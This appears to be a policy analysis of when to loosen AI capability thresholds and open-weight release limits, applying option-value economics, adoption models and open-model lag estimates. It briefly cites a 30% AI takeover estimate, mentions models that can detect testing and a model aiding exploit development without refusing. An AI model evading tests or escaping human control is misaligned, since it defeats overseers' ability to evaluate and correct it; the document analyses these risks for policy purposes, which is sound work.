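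The same problem arises with a single standard for AI. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies equally to a model that would mainly help radiologists and one that would mainly help people design pathogens. The drug study suggests setting a separate required level of confidence for each capability, based on what people lose by waiting and what they would suffer if the release went wrong. This will sometimes mean loosening a threshold on fairly weak evidence, and sometimes keeping it in place even though the capability is probably safe.

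The study's numbers don't apply to AI, however. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, so the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of patients. A model that helps someone start an epidemic could kill millions of people who never used it. A regulator can also withdraw a drug, even if it can't undo the injuries already caused, so approving a drug is more like widening hosted access to a model than publishing its weights. Nobody has data on the harms and benefits of AI capabilities comparable to the data in a national study of disease.

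### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The companies that want fewer restrictions on open models argue that delay is already hurting defenders. In July 2026, a large group of them published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the number at more than 70, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, while Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* puts it at nearly 150 and adds OpenAI and xAI. The companies acknowledged that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also said that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities.

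Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, didn't sign, but he replied in a blog post a few days later. According to the Hindustan Times, he rejected a ban on open models and preferred controls on chips, mandatory safety testing and action against distillation. But he disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true".

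Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow, and they may find flaws that its developer missed. But a fix reaches only users who choose to update. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could detect this use partly because it hosts the model.

The commercial interests don't settle the matter either. The Hindustan Times points out that Nvidia sells more chips when many companies build their own AI, and that Meta's open models undercut its rivals. It adds that Amodei's proposals would favour companies that already own large amounts of computing power, including his own.

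*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a broader case about the partly recoverable costs. It argues that if the best models are always closed, everyone who needs them will depend on a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". People who have the weights can inspect a model for hidden faults, adapt it to a local language or a medical speciality, and keep their data private. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These counts are evidence that many people experiment with open models, but they don't measure how useful the results are. The Hugging Face case is better evidence for the privacy benefit, because the responders had a specific reason to keep the attack data on their own machines.

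The commentary concludes that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce by less burdensome means. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a model, not those who want to loosen a threshold. Much of the commentary's case rests on the lack of evidence that AI was causing serious harm. In 2025 it could call the advantage that the best models gave to malicious actors "negligible", but that is out of date for cyberattacks. After its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that capabilities which had seemed theoretical did apply in real-world settings. The argument about dependence doesn't rely on the risk being small, but it must be weighed against a larger risk than in 2025.

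AI Frontiers would also allow governments to require an outside evaluation before release and a written justification that accounts for known and foreseeable risks. These requirements are fairly demanding, but a developer could meet them for an open model, and the delay might be short if the evaluation found nothing serious.

### Could releasing a dangerous model reduce a greater danger?

A more unusual argument is that releasing an open model might be better than withholding it, even though the release would cause many deaths. The Effective Altruism Forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* makes this argument about models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it estimates that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation,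 compared with a world where no such open models exist and closed models have good safeguards.

The estimate of 100,000 expected deaths is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and in most years there might be no attack at all. It comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people. The author thinks the models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points or a real chance of something worse than COVID-19. The author expects the worst outcomes to contribute much of the total, and calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many competent terrorists there are.

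Given these figures, the author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights would justify release. The author values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the annual damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that damage, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model only as a hosted service.

The argument for release is instead that it may reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and perhaps kill most people. The author puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies retrain models and study their internal workings, which may help them learn how to control later systems. Capable open models may also make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do. The author thinks these effects probably reduce the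 risk of takeover enough to outweigh the deaths that release could cause, but doesn't calculate the reduction.

The reduction in takeover risk wouldn't have to be large. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 100,000 deaths are about 0.0012% of the population. If a takeover would kill nearly everyone, lowering its probability by about 0.0012 percentage points would therefore save as many lives in expectation as a year of open release would take. Nobody can measure a change that small, which weakens the argument as much as it helps it. The author concedes that open models could also speed up progress towards more dangerous AI. If the net effect were an increase in takeover risk of the same size, release would cause twice as many deaths in expectation as originally estimated.

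The author calls release "a large tax in blood" and doesn't campaign for it, but advises people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against it. This advice applies only up to a certain level of capability. The author expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Models that greatly speed up research into new biological weapons would probably also be too dangerous to release.

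If the argument is right, a restriction can cause a very large, unrecoverable loss, because safety research that comes after a takeover is useless. But the author also says that open weights would have a much smaller benefit if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. A company could do that under contract, without giving the model to terrorists. Much of the research is therefore lost because companies keep researchers out, and an authority could reduce that loss while keeping the limit on publication.

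### Do authorities lift restrictions they no longer need?

Treating over-restriction as recoverable also assumes that the authority will loosen a restriction once it becomes unnecessary. Recent cases are mixed. The US government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days. Forlini reports that it had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its cyber safeguards. OpenAI released the model in July. The European Commission has been slower to act on the 2025 proposal to raise its compute threshold.

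Who is harmed may explain some of this difference. The Fable suspension affected a named product with very many users, and its developer could complain directly to the government. A general threshold may instead discourage a university from publishing a model or a founder from starting a company. The people who would have used that model or the company's products don't know what they are missing, so they don't complain. Officials, like drug regulators, also have an incentive to avoid the more visible error. They would face an inquiry if they lifted restrictions on a model and it contributed to an attack, but probably not if hospitals got a useful tool two years late.

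Established companies can add to the delay. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing and export controls on the most capable models, and that developers of closed models can comply with such rules more easily because they control how people use their products. A company that can meet a requirement has little reason to seek its removal if the requirement keeps competitors out. But established companies don't all want the same thing. OpenAI and Google signed the July letter, and the Fable order hurt Anthropic. Their influence will probably shorten some restrictions and prolong others, depending on whose products the restrictions affect.

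Delay of this kind can add up even if the authority reviews its rules regularly. Suppose it reviews an unnecessary restriction once a year and has a one-in-four chance of lifting it each time. The restriction will last four more years on average. An estimate of the loss should therefore use the delay that the authority's record makes likely, which may be much longer than the time to the next review. The rule may also lose credibility while it remains in force if people come to see it as pointless.

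### Measuring the loss: b and k

If a capability is in fact safe enough to release, two quantities measure the loss from delaying its release. The first, **b**, is the benefit lost per year of delay. It includes only benefits that people can't already get from other models or through vetted access. In the Hugging Face case, b was smaller because GLM-5.2 was available.

The second quantity, **k**, is the share of the cost that is never recovered, between 0 and 1. If b and k stay constant, a delay of T years costs b × T while it lasts and leaves a permanent loss of k × b × T. For example, suppose a restriction costs €100 million a year. Developers later recover €80 million of this through delayed sales, while the other €20 million is damage from breaches that defenders would have prevented. Then b is €100 million a year and k is 0.2, so a three-year delay leaves a permanent loss of €60 million.

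Calling over-restriction recoverable assumes that k is close to zero. This is reasonable for a rule that mainly creates paperwork, but k is close to one for a rule that holds back a tool that would save lives every year. Commey includes a separate term for one-time losses that nobody can reverse. In the baseline, this term is zero for controlled access and positive for open release. Commey varies this assumption in other runs because a restriction can also do permanent damage.

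Both k and b can change over time. A research group may survive one year without access to capable models but break up after five, in which case k rises as the delay continues. The value of b may fall if other tools catch up, or rise if attackers improve and defenders need the model more.

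## How does option value change the decision?

The quantity b measures what people lose in a year of unnecessary delay. An authority deciding whether to loosen a threshold also needs to know what it might gain by waiting, since testers may find out during that year whether the capability is dangerous. Economists worked out how to value this kind of waiting in the 1970s, while studying land use.

### A result from land conservation

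Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) analysed the choice between preserving land and developing it, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Suppose someone owns a forest. She can leave it standing now and still clear it next year, but once she has cleared it she can't get the original forest back. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that she probably has a good idea of what crops the land would yield. She knows much less about what the forest is worth, because it might contain valuable genetic information that nobody has looked for.

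In a conventional cost-benefit test, she would multiply each possible value of the forest by its probability, add up the results and compare the total with the value of the farm. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this test favours clearing the forest too often if the owner will know more next year. The test compares the farm with keeping the forest for ever. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth more than having to keep it whatever she finds.

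The result depends on learning as well as irreversibility. The OECD notes that the owner gains nothing by delay if nothing can resolve her ignorance. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the reasoning holds even for someone who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average outcome. Irreversible actions can still be justified. In Arrow and Fisher's view, irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and the decision-maker then weighs those benefits against the costs in the usual way.

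### Publishing now or in a year

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. The figures here are illustrative and could be in millions of euros. Publishing now brings a benefit of b = 10 in the first year. From the second year, the model brings a further benefit of B = 50 if the capability is safe, or a loss of L = 200 if it isn't. The probability that it is unsafe is p = 0.2. If the authority waits, testers find out during the first year whether the capability is safe, and the authority allows publication only if it is.

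| | Safe (80%) | Unsafe (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish now** | 10 + 50 = 60 | 10 − 200 = −190 | 10 |
| **Wait a year, then decide** | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| **Never publish** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing now passes the conventional test because its expected value is 10, while never publishing is worth zero. But waiting is worth 40. The authority gives up 10 in the first year and avoids a 20% chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 40.

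The general rule follows from writing out the two expected values:

publish now = b + (1 − p)B − pL

wait = (1 − p)B

The term (1 − p)B appears in both expressions and cancels, so publishing now is better only if b > pL. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, derive the same rule for land. The owner should develop at once only if the first-period benefit exceeds the later loss multiplied by its probability.

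The rule b > pL is much stricter than the conventional test. With these figures, publication passes the conventional test if p is below 24%, where 10 + 50(1 − p) − 200p equals zero. Under the stricter rule, p must be below 10/200, or 5%. An authority that saw a 10% chance of danger would publish under the conventional test, but would do better to wait.

B doesn't appear in the rule, and this matters for arguments about AI. A developer may be right that a model will bring huge benefits for decades. Those benefits are a reason to publish it eventually, but people will still get them if the model comes out a year later. The case for publishing now has to rest on what people would lose during that year, such as the help the model would give defenders in preventing data breaches.

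The rule also shows how societal adaptation can justify loosening a threshold. If better defences reduced L from 200 to below 50, publishing now would be the right choice even if p were still 20%. The authority would need evidence about the defences but no new evidence about the model.

### What quasi-option value measures

Quasi-option value is the amount by which learning raises the value of waiting. To calculate it, suppose that the authority doesn't publish in the first year. Then compare what it can expect if it will learn the truth before it decides again with what it can expect if it won't:

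quasi-option value = E[max(publish, withhold)] − max(E[publish], E[withhold])

E stands for the expected value, and the payoffs are those from the second year onwards. In the first term, the authority finds out whether the model is safe and then picks the better action, which is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40. In the second term, it has to choose without knowing. Publishing would be worth 40 − 40 = 0, the same as withholding, so the term is zero. The quasi-option value is therefore 40.

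Fisher shows that quasi-option value is never negative. The authority can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway.

Fisher and Hanemann explain option value as a kind of tax on the irreversible choice, which corrects the mistake of ignoring future information. In the example, publishing now appeared to be worth 10. Subtracting the option value of 40 lowers that to −30, so the authority waits.

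Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised a related measure for business investments, the value of the option to postpone. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that this is a different quantity. It is the best the authority can do if it is free to wait, minus the best it can do if it must publish now or never. In the example, that is 40 − 10 = 30, which is also the most the authority should be willing to pay for the year's tests.

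Traeger shows that comparing the expected value of publishing now with the quasi-option value alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose that p is 10% instead of 20%. Publishing now is worth 10 + 45 − 20 = 35. Waiting is worth 45 with learning and 25 without it, so the quasi-option value is 20. That is less than 35, but it leaves out the 25 that the authority could expect from publishing next year even if it learned nothing, which Traeger calls the "simple option value". Waiting is worth 20 + 25 = 45, so it is still better.

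The safer method is therefore to compare acting now directly with waiting, and to include the chance to learn in the value of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann agree with an earlier critic that quasi-option value results from this kind of analysis and should not be estimated separately. An authority that has already allowed for learning counts the same advantage twice if it adds a premium because publication is irreversible.

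Quasi-option value may also matter less than more basic uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this effect was considerably less important than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Estimates of b and L for an AI capability are probably much rougher than estimates of a forest's value, so an authority may gain more from improving its estimates than from refining its treatment of option value.

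### How much the year has to teach

In the example, a year of testing shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, but no real testing programme is that reliable. Let q be the probability that the year of testing reveals the danger if there is one, and assume for now that the tests never raise a false alarm. An authority that waits will still publish a dangerous model with probability p(1 − q), so waiting is worth (1 − p)B − p(1 − q)L. This exceeds the value of publishing now by pqL − b. If publishing now passes the conventional test, waiting is better only if pqL > b.

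With the original figures, 40q must exceed 10, so q must be above 0.25. The delay is worthwhile if testers have a 30% chance of finding a real danger, but not if they have a 20% chance. False alarms raise this threshold. Suppose testers would wrongly condemn a safe model 10% of the time and the authority would then withhold it for good. This reduces the expected benefit of delay by 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 4, so q must be above 0.35.

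Anyone defending a delay should therefore be able to explain what testers will do during the year and why they are likely to find a danger that earlier tests missed. If nobody plans any new work, q is close to zero. It is also lower for models that can detect testing.

The rule also shows when to stop waiting. Suppose each year of testing has a 50% chance of revealing a danger if one exists, and each further year of waiting gives up another 10 but leaves the other payoffs unchanged. If the first year's tests find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

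| Years of tests that found nothing | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected loss avoided by waiting another year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | Wait |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1 | Wait |
| 2 | 5.9% | 5.9 | Publish |

The authority should publish after two years, even though there is still a 5.9% chance that the model is dangerous. A third year would avoid an expected loss of 5.9 but give up a benefit of 10. Option value can therefore justify a delay, but not waiting for proof of safety. The answer depends on testers trying something new each year. If they repeated the first year's tests in the second, they would learn almost nothing, and the authority should publish after one year.

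### When waiting also does lasting damage

In the example, all of b is lost permanently, so k, the share of the loss that people never recover, is 1. If k were 0.2, a year's delay would cause a permanent loss of only 2, and the acceptable chance of danger would fall from 5% to 1%. The case for waiting is stronger when people can recover more of the loss.

But a delay can also do lasting damage, such as breaking up a research group. Call this additional cost K (an amount of money, unlike the share k). Publishing now is better if b + K > pqL. When q is 1, the right-hand side is 40, so a K of 30 removes the whole advantage of waiting. Waiting is then worth 40 − 30 = 10, the same as publishing now. When q is 0.5, the right-hand side is 20, so a K of 10 is enough.

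K could reach 30 even if serious damage is unlikely. Suppose attackers using other tools have a 10% chance of causing lasting damage of 300 during the year, and defenders with the open model would have prevented it. The expected loss is 30, which counts towards K only if defenders had no other tool that would have prevented the damage. The damage would be as permanent as the harm the authority is trying to avoid.

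Economists have met the same problem in climate policy. Some people argue that governments should postpone controls on emissions because the science is advancing quickly and money spent on controls can't be recovered. The OECD replies that waiting allows more warming, which may also be irreversible. Waiting preserves the option of not spending the money but may lose the option of a cooler climate. Irreversibility alone doesn't favour either side, so governments have to estimate how much each option is worth.

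Sunk costs are a better argument against imposing an AI threshold than for loosening one. When a regulator first imposes a threshold, companies have to hire evaluators and strengthen their security, and they can't recover all of that money if the threshold proves unnecessary. This is a reason to wait before imposing it. By the time anyone proposes loosening it, the companies already above it have paid many of these set-up costs, so keeping it for another year costs them mainly running expenses and lost business. But companies about to cross the threshold for the first time could still avoid the set-up costs if it were loosened.

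Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Knowing that a loss is irreversible is therefore little help in making a decision, and an authority has to ask how large each loss would be and how much of it later action could repair.

### When the answer depends on preferences

The rule b > pL assumes that publication is all or nothing and that an extra euro is worth the same however rich people are. Under these assumptions, the prospect of learning always strengthens the case for waiting, but without them it may not.

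Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask how much people should use a product today if it may cause damage later and scientists will by then know more about that damage. The prospect of better knowledge has two opposing effects. It makes using the product now less risky, because people will be better able to respond to the damage. But it also gives people a reason to use less now, because doing so leaves them freer to act on what scientists discover. They find that the prospect of scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence (how strongly they respond to a riskier future by saving more) is more than twice their absolute risk aversion (how much they dislike a gamble).

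If u is the utility people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′ and prudence is −u‴/u″. One common formula is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Risk aversion is then γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often assume that γ is above 1, in which case the prospect of better science doesn't justify earlier prevention in this model.

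*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to caution. It builds on a theorem by Larry Epstein, which gives a sufficient condition for irreversibility to favour the more flexible choice, and concludes that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. But the effect fails when people are very unwilling to move consumption between years, because they may find it too painful to give something up now for flexibility later.

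These complications matter more for some AI decisions than for others. Publishing a model's weights is close to all or nothing, so the simple rule fits fairly well. A compute threshold can be set anywhere on a scale, so it is harder to predict how future learning should affect the choice. The size of the stakes also matters. Adding up gains and losses in money is reasonable when both are small compared with the whole economy, but a severe pandemic could leave people so much worse off that simple addition would understate the harm.

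### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The worked example also assumes that the authority can learn while the model is unpublished. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, because the information doesn't depend on the irreversible act. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without clearing the forest. With dependent learning, the act produces the information, as when an oil company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell.

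The case for acting to some extent is stronger if people can get the information only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann think that learning that doesn't depend on acting is more often the relevant kind in environmental decisions. They add that even when learning does depend on acting, it matters how much action is necessary. For example, a drilling company may learn most of what it needs to know from a few exploratory wells.

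Two economic models of AI lead to different advice largely because they rest on different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Some of the sectors that have adopted it then cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Any disaster comes to light at a random time that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched, so each year without bad news makes a disaster less likely, even if nobody is using the technology.

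A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the damage it would suffer if it couldn't switch back. This is a multi-year version of b > pL. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should go first, and the others should follow as the chance of a disaster falls. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster and assume that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

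Adoption is so slow partly because learning is slow. With these figures, 20 years without bad news reduce the chance of a disaster only from 20% to about 8%. A better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its capability. More of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay matters less. Acemoglu and Lensman don't present the dates as forecasts. They acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values they chose, and note that early adoption might help society learn.

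In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) uses a two-period model in which regulators learn about harm only from real use. If AI is harmful, the chance that they find out in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so they learn nothing with no adoption and are certain to find out with full adoption. Gans calls this "learning by doing" and describes the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model as "lab learning".

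When adoption is reversible, learning by doing favours speed. Suppose, to illustrate, that a hosted model brings a benefit of 10 a year and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 40 a year. Over a single year, it is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25%. But if a year of full use reveals the truth and the provider can then withdraw the model, it is worth trying for up to a 40% chance of harm. At 40%, the expected damage in the first year is 16, which exceeds the benefit by 6. The second year makes up the difference, because there is a 60% chance that the model is safe and brings another 10. (These calculations ignore discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later years.)

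When adoption is irreversible, regulators in Gans's model may do best to start with partial adoption. With the same benefit and damage and a 20% chance of harm, a regulator who could never learn would adopt the AI model fully at once. One who learns through use should limit adoption to two-thirds in the first year, because any harmful use will have to continue. If the chance of harm is 27%, a regulator who couldn't learn would reject the AI model altogether, but one who learns through use should start at about 45% adoption, since a year without visible harm would justify full adoption.

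Gans compares the best rate of adoption in the first period with the rate that would be best if regulators could never learn:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulators learn through use** | Faster | Slower if AI looks worthwhile at the start; faster or unchanged if it doesn't |
| **Regulators learn in the lab** | Unchanged | Slower if AI looks worthwhile at the start; unchanged if it doesn't |

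Published weights belong in the right-hand column because nobody can withdraw them. But neither model fits them exactly, since adoption can grow in steps in both. A developer can't publish weights to two-thirds of the world, or only to the sectors where misuse would do little damage. If publication is all or nothing and only publication can reveal the danger, the evidence comes too late to affect the decision. In the worked example, q would then be zero, waiting would have no advantage, and the conventional test would be the right one.

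In practice, an authority can usually learn something about a model without publishing its weights. For example, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before release by retraining them for harmful purposes. Hosted access also lets a developer learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model. Gans's argument for speed therefore supports wider hosted access much more than it supports publishing weights.

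The kind of harm also matters. Gans considers lab learning suitable where the process under study works the same way in the outside world, as it does for many drugs and building materials, but less suitable where the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but over a longer period it might also give them new ways to learn, which a short trial could miss. Likewise, Microsoft found out how people were misusing VibeVoice only after releasing it. So a year of testing will probably reveal more about a model's ability to help design a pathogen than about its effects on fraud or education. Learning about pathogens from public use is also much harder to justify, because the evidence might be an epidemic.

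Gans adds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it through use, because regulators gain less from discovering early that a model is harmful when it can do less damage.

### When nobody knows how large the loss could be

To apply the rule b > pL, an authority needs a figure for L, but nobody has a reliable upper limit on L for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. The rule requires p to be below b/L, so the acceptable probability falls as L rises. If b is 10, p must be below 5% when L is 200 and below 0.05% when L is 20,000. If L has no limit, no probability above zero is low enough.

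In that case, option value no longer supports waiting. The reason to wait was that the authority might learn enough to publish. If it would publish only when certain that the model was safe, and no test can provide certainty, another year of testing can't change its decision, and the delay becomes a permanent ban. Someone who defends a delay on grounds of option value has to treat L as very large but finite and accept that some amount of evidence would be enough to publish.

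A different argument for caution relies on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law, and that it obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction even though scientists don't agree on the probability. Such a duty would rule out doing nothing, but a regulator would still have to work out whether keeping a particular threshold reduces the risk, and by how much.

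A common objection to strong versions of the principle is that they can forbid every option. Publishing a model's weights might contribute to a pandemic, but withholding them might leave outside researchers less able to prevent an AI takeover, which is one argument for accepting the deaths that open models could cause. If any chance of catastrophe is enough to reject an option, the authority must reject both, but it has to choose one. It therefore has to compare the probabilities, even if they are rough.

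For a model that is close to being useful for biological weapons, it is still reasonable to give more weight to the danger of publishing it than to the danger of withholding it. Testers can check several of the steps by which a published model might help someone make a pathogen. The route from a withheld model to a takeover has more steps that nobody can test, and a company could avoid much of the danger of withholding by giving safety researchers access under contract.

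An authority can also choose a deliberately low figure for the loss and calculate the probability above which waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that waiting a year to publish a model would permanently lose $10 billion in benefits, and that testers have a 50% chance of finding a real danger. Suppose the danger is a pandemic that would kill 30 million people, the toll that the Effective Altruism Forum post gives for COVID-19. At $1 million a life, the lowest value in that post, the loss would be $30 trillion. Waiting is then better if the chance that publication would lead to such a pandemic is above 10 billion / (0.5 × 30 trillion), or about 0.07%. If the true loss could be larger, an even smaller chance would justify the delay.

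## Does holding the line help if others release anyway?

The rule that waiting is better when pqL exceeds b + K assumes that a capability stays out of circulation until the authority allows its release. But the authority can't restrict developers outside its reach. If one of them publishes an equivalent model in six months, the restriction delays attackers by six months and deprives everyone else of the model's benefits for the same period.

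### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a model gives the same instructions as a library book, publishing it adds almost no risk, however alarming the instructions are. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their assessment. The assessor specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk, assesses the existing defences, presents evidence of the risk the open model would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

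In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons to determine how large the marginal risk was. Governments now test the hacking abilities of open models directly, so there is much more evidence on cyberattacks.

The answer also depends on what the new model is compared with. An open model may add risk even if a hosted model can already do everything it can, because the hosted model's provider can refuse requests and close accounts. If the comparison is with open models that are already public, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator permits any release that adds less than 3 units of expected annual harm, and ten developers, one after another, publish models that each add 2. Every release is permitted, and together they raise expected annual harm by 20 units.

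The harm a release adds depends on whether anyone else would have published an equivalent model. If nobody would have, the release spreads the capability permanently and adds all the harm that follows. If someone would have done so later, the release only brings the spread forward, and it adds only the harm that happens because attackers got the model early.

### How far open models lag behind

Several groups estimate this interval by asking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as today's best open ones. The research institute Epoch AI uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applies a version of the index to hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka (2026) counts the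 lag in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, October 2025** | General capability since January 2023 | 3 months on average |
| **Epoch AI, May 2026** | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| **AISI, July 2026** | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| **Barry, October 2026** | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
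| **Raschka, 3 December 2026** | Model scores, 2024 to 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

These figures depend on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open model that scores slightly lower, but within the margin of error, therefore counts as having caught up. If it must score higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. Epoch adds that even this may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

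AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker might face. In 2025, AISI's internal tests had put open models six to ten months behind closed ones.

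A developer's own comparisons can make the gap seem closed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. The same model was six to seven months behind on the broader index that Barry used.

All these measurements show when closed models had the abilities that open models have now, not how long open developers will need to match today's closed models. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The results also don't show how far open models lag in biology.

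The lag also depends on policy. Chinese companies develop many of the leading open models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones, despite a roughly sixteenfold US advantage in computing power, and argues that China couldn't keep up without American help. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the US has since tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and American developers have made distillation harder. These measures could widen the lag to nine months. Raschka's figure of 93 days doesn't show this yet, but restrictions on training would take time to affect new releases.

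### Kimi K3 and the hardware it needs

The gap between closed and open models matters when a closed developer is considering publishing its weights, but the effect of the leading open developer holding back depends on how soon another open developer would match its model. In mid-2026 that was very soon. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model when it came out in June. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading US models at hacking but better than GLM-5.2, and that it helped develop exploits without refusing. Even if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers would have had a better model within two months.

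However, someone who has a model's files may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models runs on one such chip. Commey points out that a small hospital may be able to download a model but not use it, and the same is true of a lone criminal.

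People without the hardware can rent it, or pay a company that runs the model for its customers. That company could monitor them, but they can look for one that doesn't. They can also wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year. An individual attacker may therefore get a practical substitute several months after a well-equipped attacker does.

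Price can work in the other direction. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. DeepSeek's model was worse at these attacks, but an attacker may accept that because about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Opus.

### Adding substitutes to the rule

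Let s be the probability that somebody else publishes an equivalent model while the authority waits. If that happens, people suffer the loss L from a dangerous capability whether or not the authority has held back its own developers. Waiting can prevent the loss only in the remaining cases, so it is better only if:

(1 − s)pqL > b + K

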